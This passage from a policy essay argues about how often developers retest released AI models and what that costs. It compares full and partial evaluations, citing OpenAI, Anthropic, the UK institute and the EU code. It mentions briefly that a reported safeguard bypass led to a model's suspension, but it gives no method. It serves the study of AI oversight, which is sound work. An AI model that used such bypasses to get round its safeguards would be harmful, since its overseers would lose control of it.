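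It is hard to know how much the second round of tests added. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI was already strengthening its safeguards by 18 August, partly because of the preliminary evidence about Astra. The company had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning. Still, the case shows that 25 more days of work can turn a tentative conclusion into a firm one.

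After release, developers have usually acted in response to outside events. Users' complaints and its own review of early use led OpenAI to roll back GPT-4o, and a report from Amazon researchers led to the suspension of Fable 5. Anthropic then ran further tests and added a safeguard before the model returned. This resembles the plan above, with a reported bypass triggering the new tests.

No developer appears to have publicly reported restricting a released model because of a scheduled retest. Developers may rarely run such tests, rarely publish the results, or rarely find problems. Publishing retests that find no problems would help distinguish these explanations, and would show how long a typical result stays valid.

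### The cost of testing again

Evaluators are short of time, so every retest of an old model may take time away from testing a new one. Suppose a developer offers five models and a full evaluation takes one team four weeks. Repeating it for every model every three months would take 80 team-weeks a year, which is nearly full-time work for two teams at one company. Much of that work would probably confirm what the team already knew.

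Anthropic's experience supports part of this objection. Its first policy required evaluations every three months. In 2024 it finished a round three days late, which gave staff time to improve their methods. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. A rushed retest can be worse than none if it gives false reassurance. The UK institute's extra 10 points took two weeks of specialist work, so a quick rerun with the old scaffold would have missed them.

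Partial retests take much less time. If each of the five models gets two days of mostly automated tests a month and one full evaluation a year, the work comes to about 44 team-weeks a year, which one team could manage. Each extra full evaluation would add four weeks. The EU code allows a similar approach. Developers can run lighter tests at chosen points, and when a full assessment is due, they don't have to repeat the parts that are still valid.

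Automated monthly tests are cheap enough to justify as a safeguard against missed triggers. A developer could save even more by testing only after a trigger, but someone has to notice it, and Anthropic didn't find out about its January 2026 security incident until August.

Specialists are still needed to find out what better scaffolds and attacks can do. Evaluators could build one strong scaffold and try it on several models, and the EU code encourages developers to share test methods and equipment. Retesting safeguards with one seven-hour attempt every three months would take only 28 hours a year per model, although different experts might get quite different results. Outside evaluators could leave the routine tests to the developer, rerun a random few to check its work, and save most of their time for the full evaluations.
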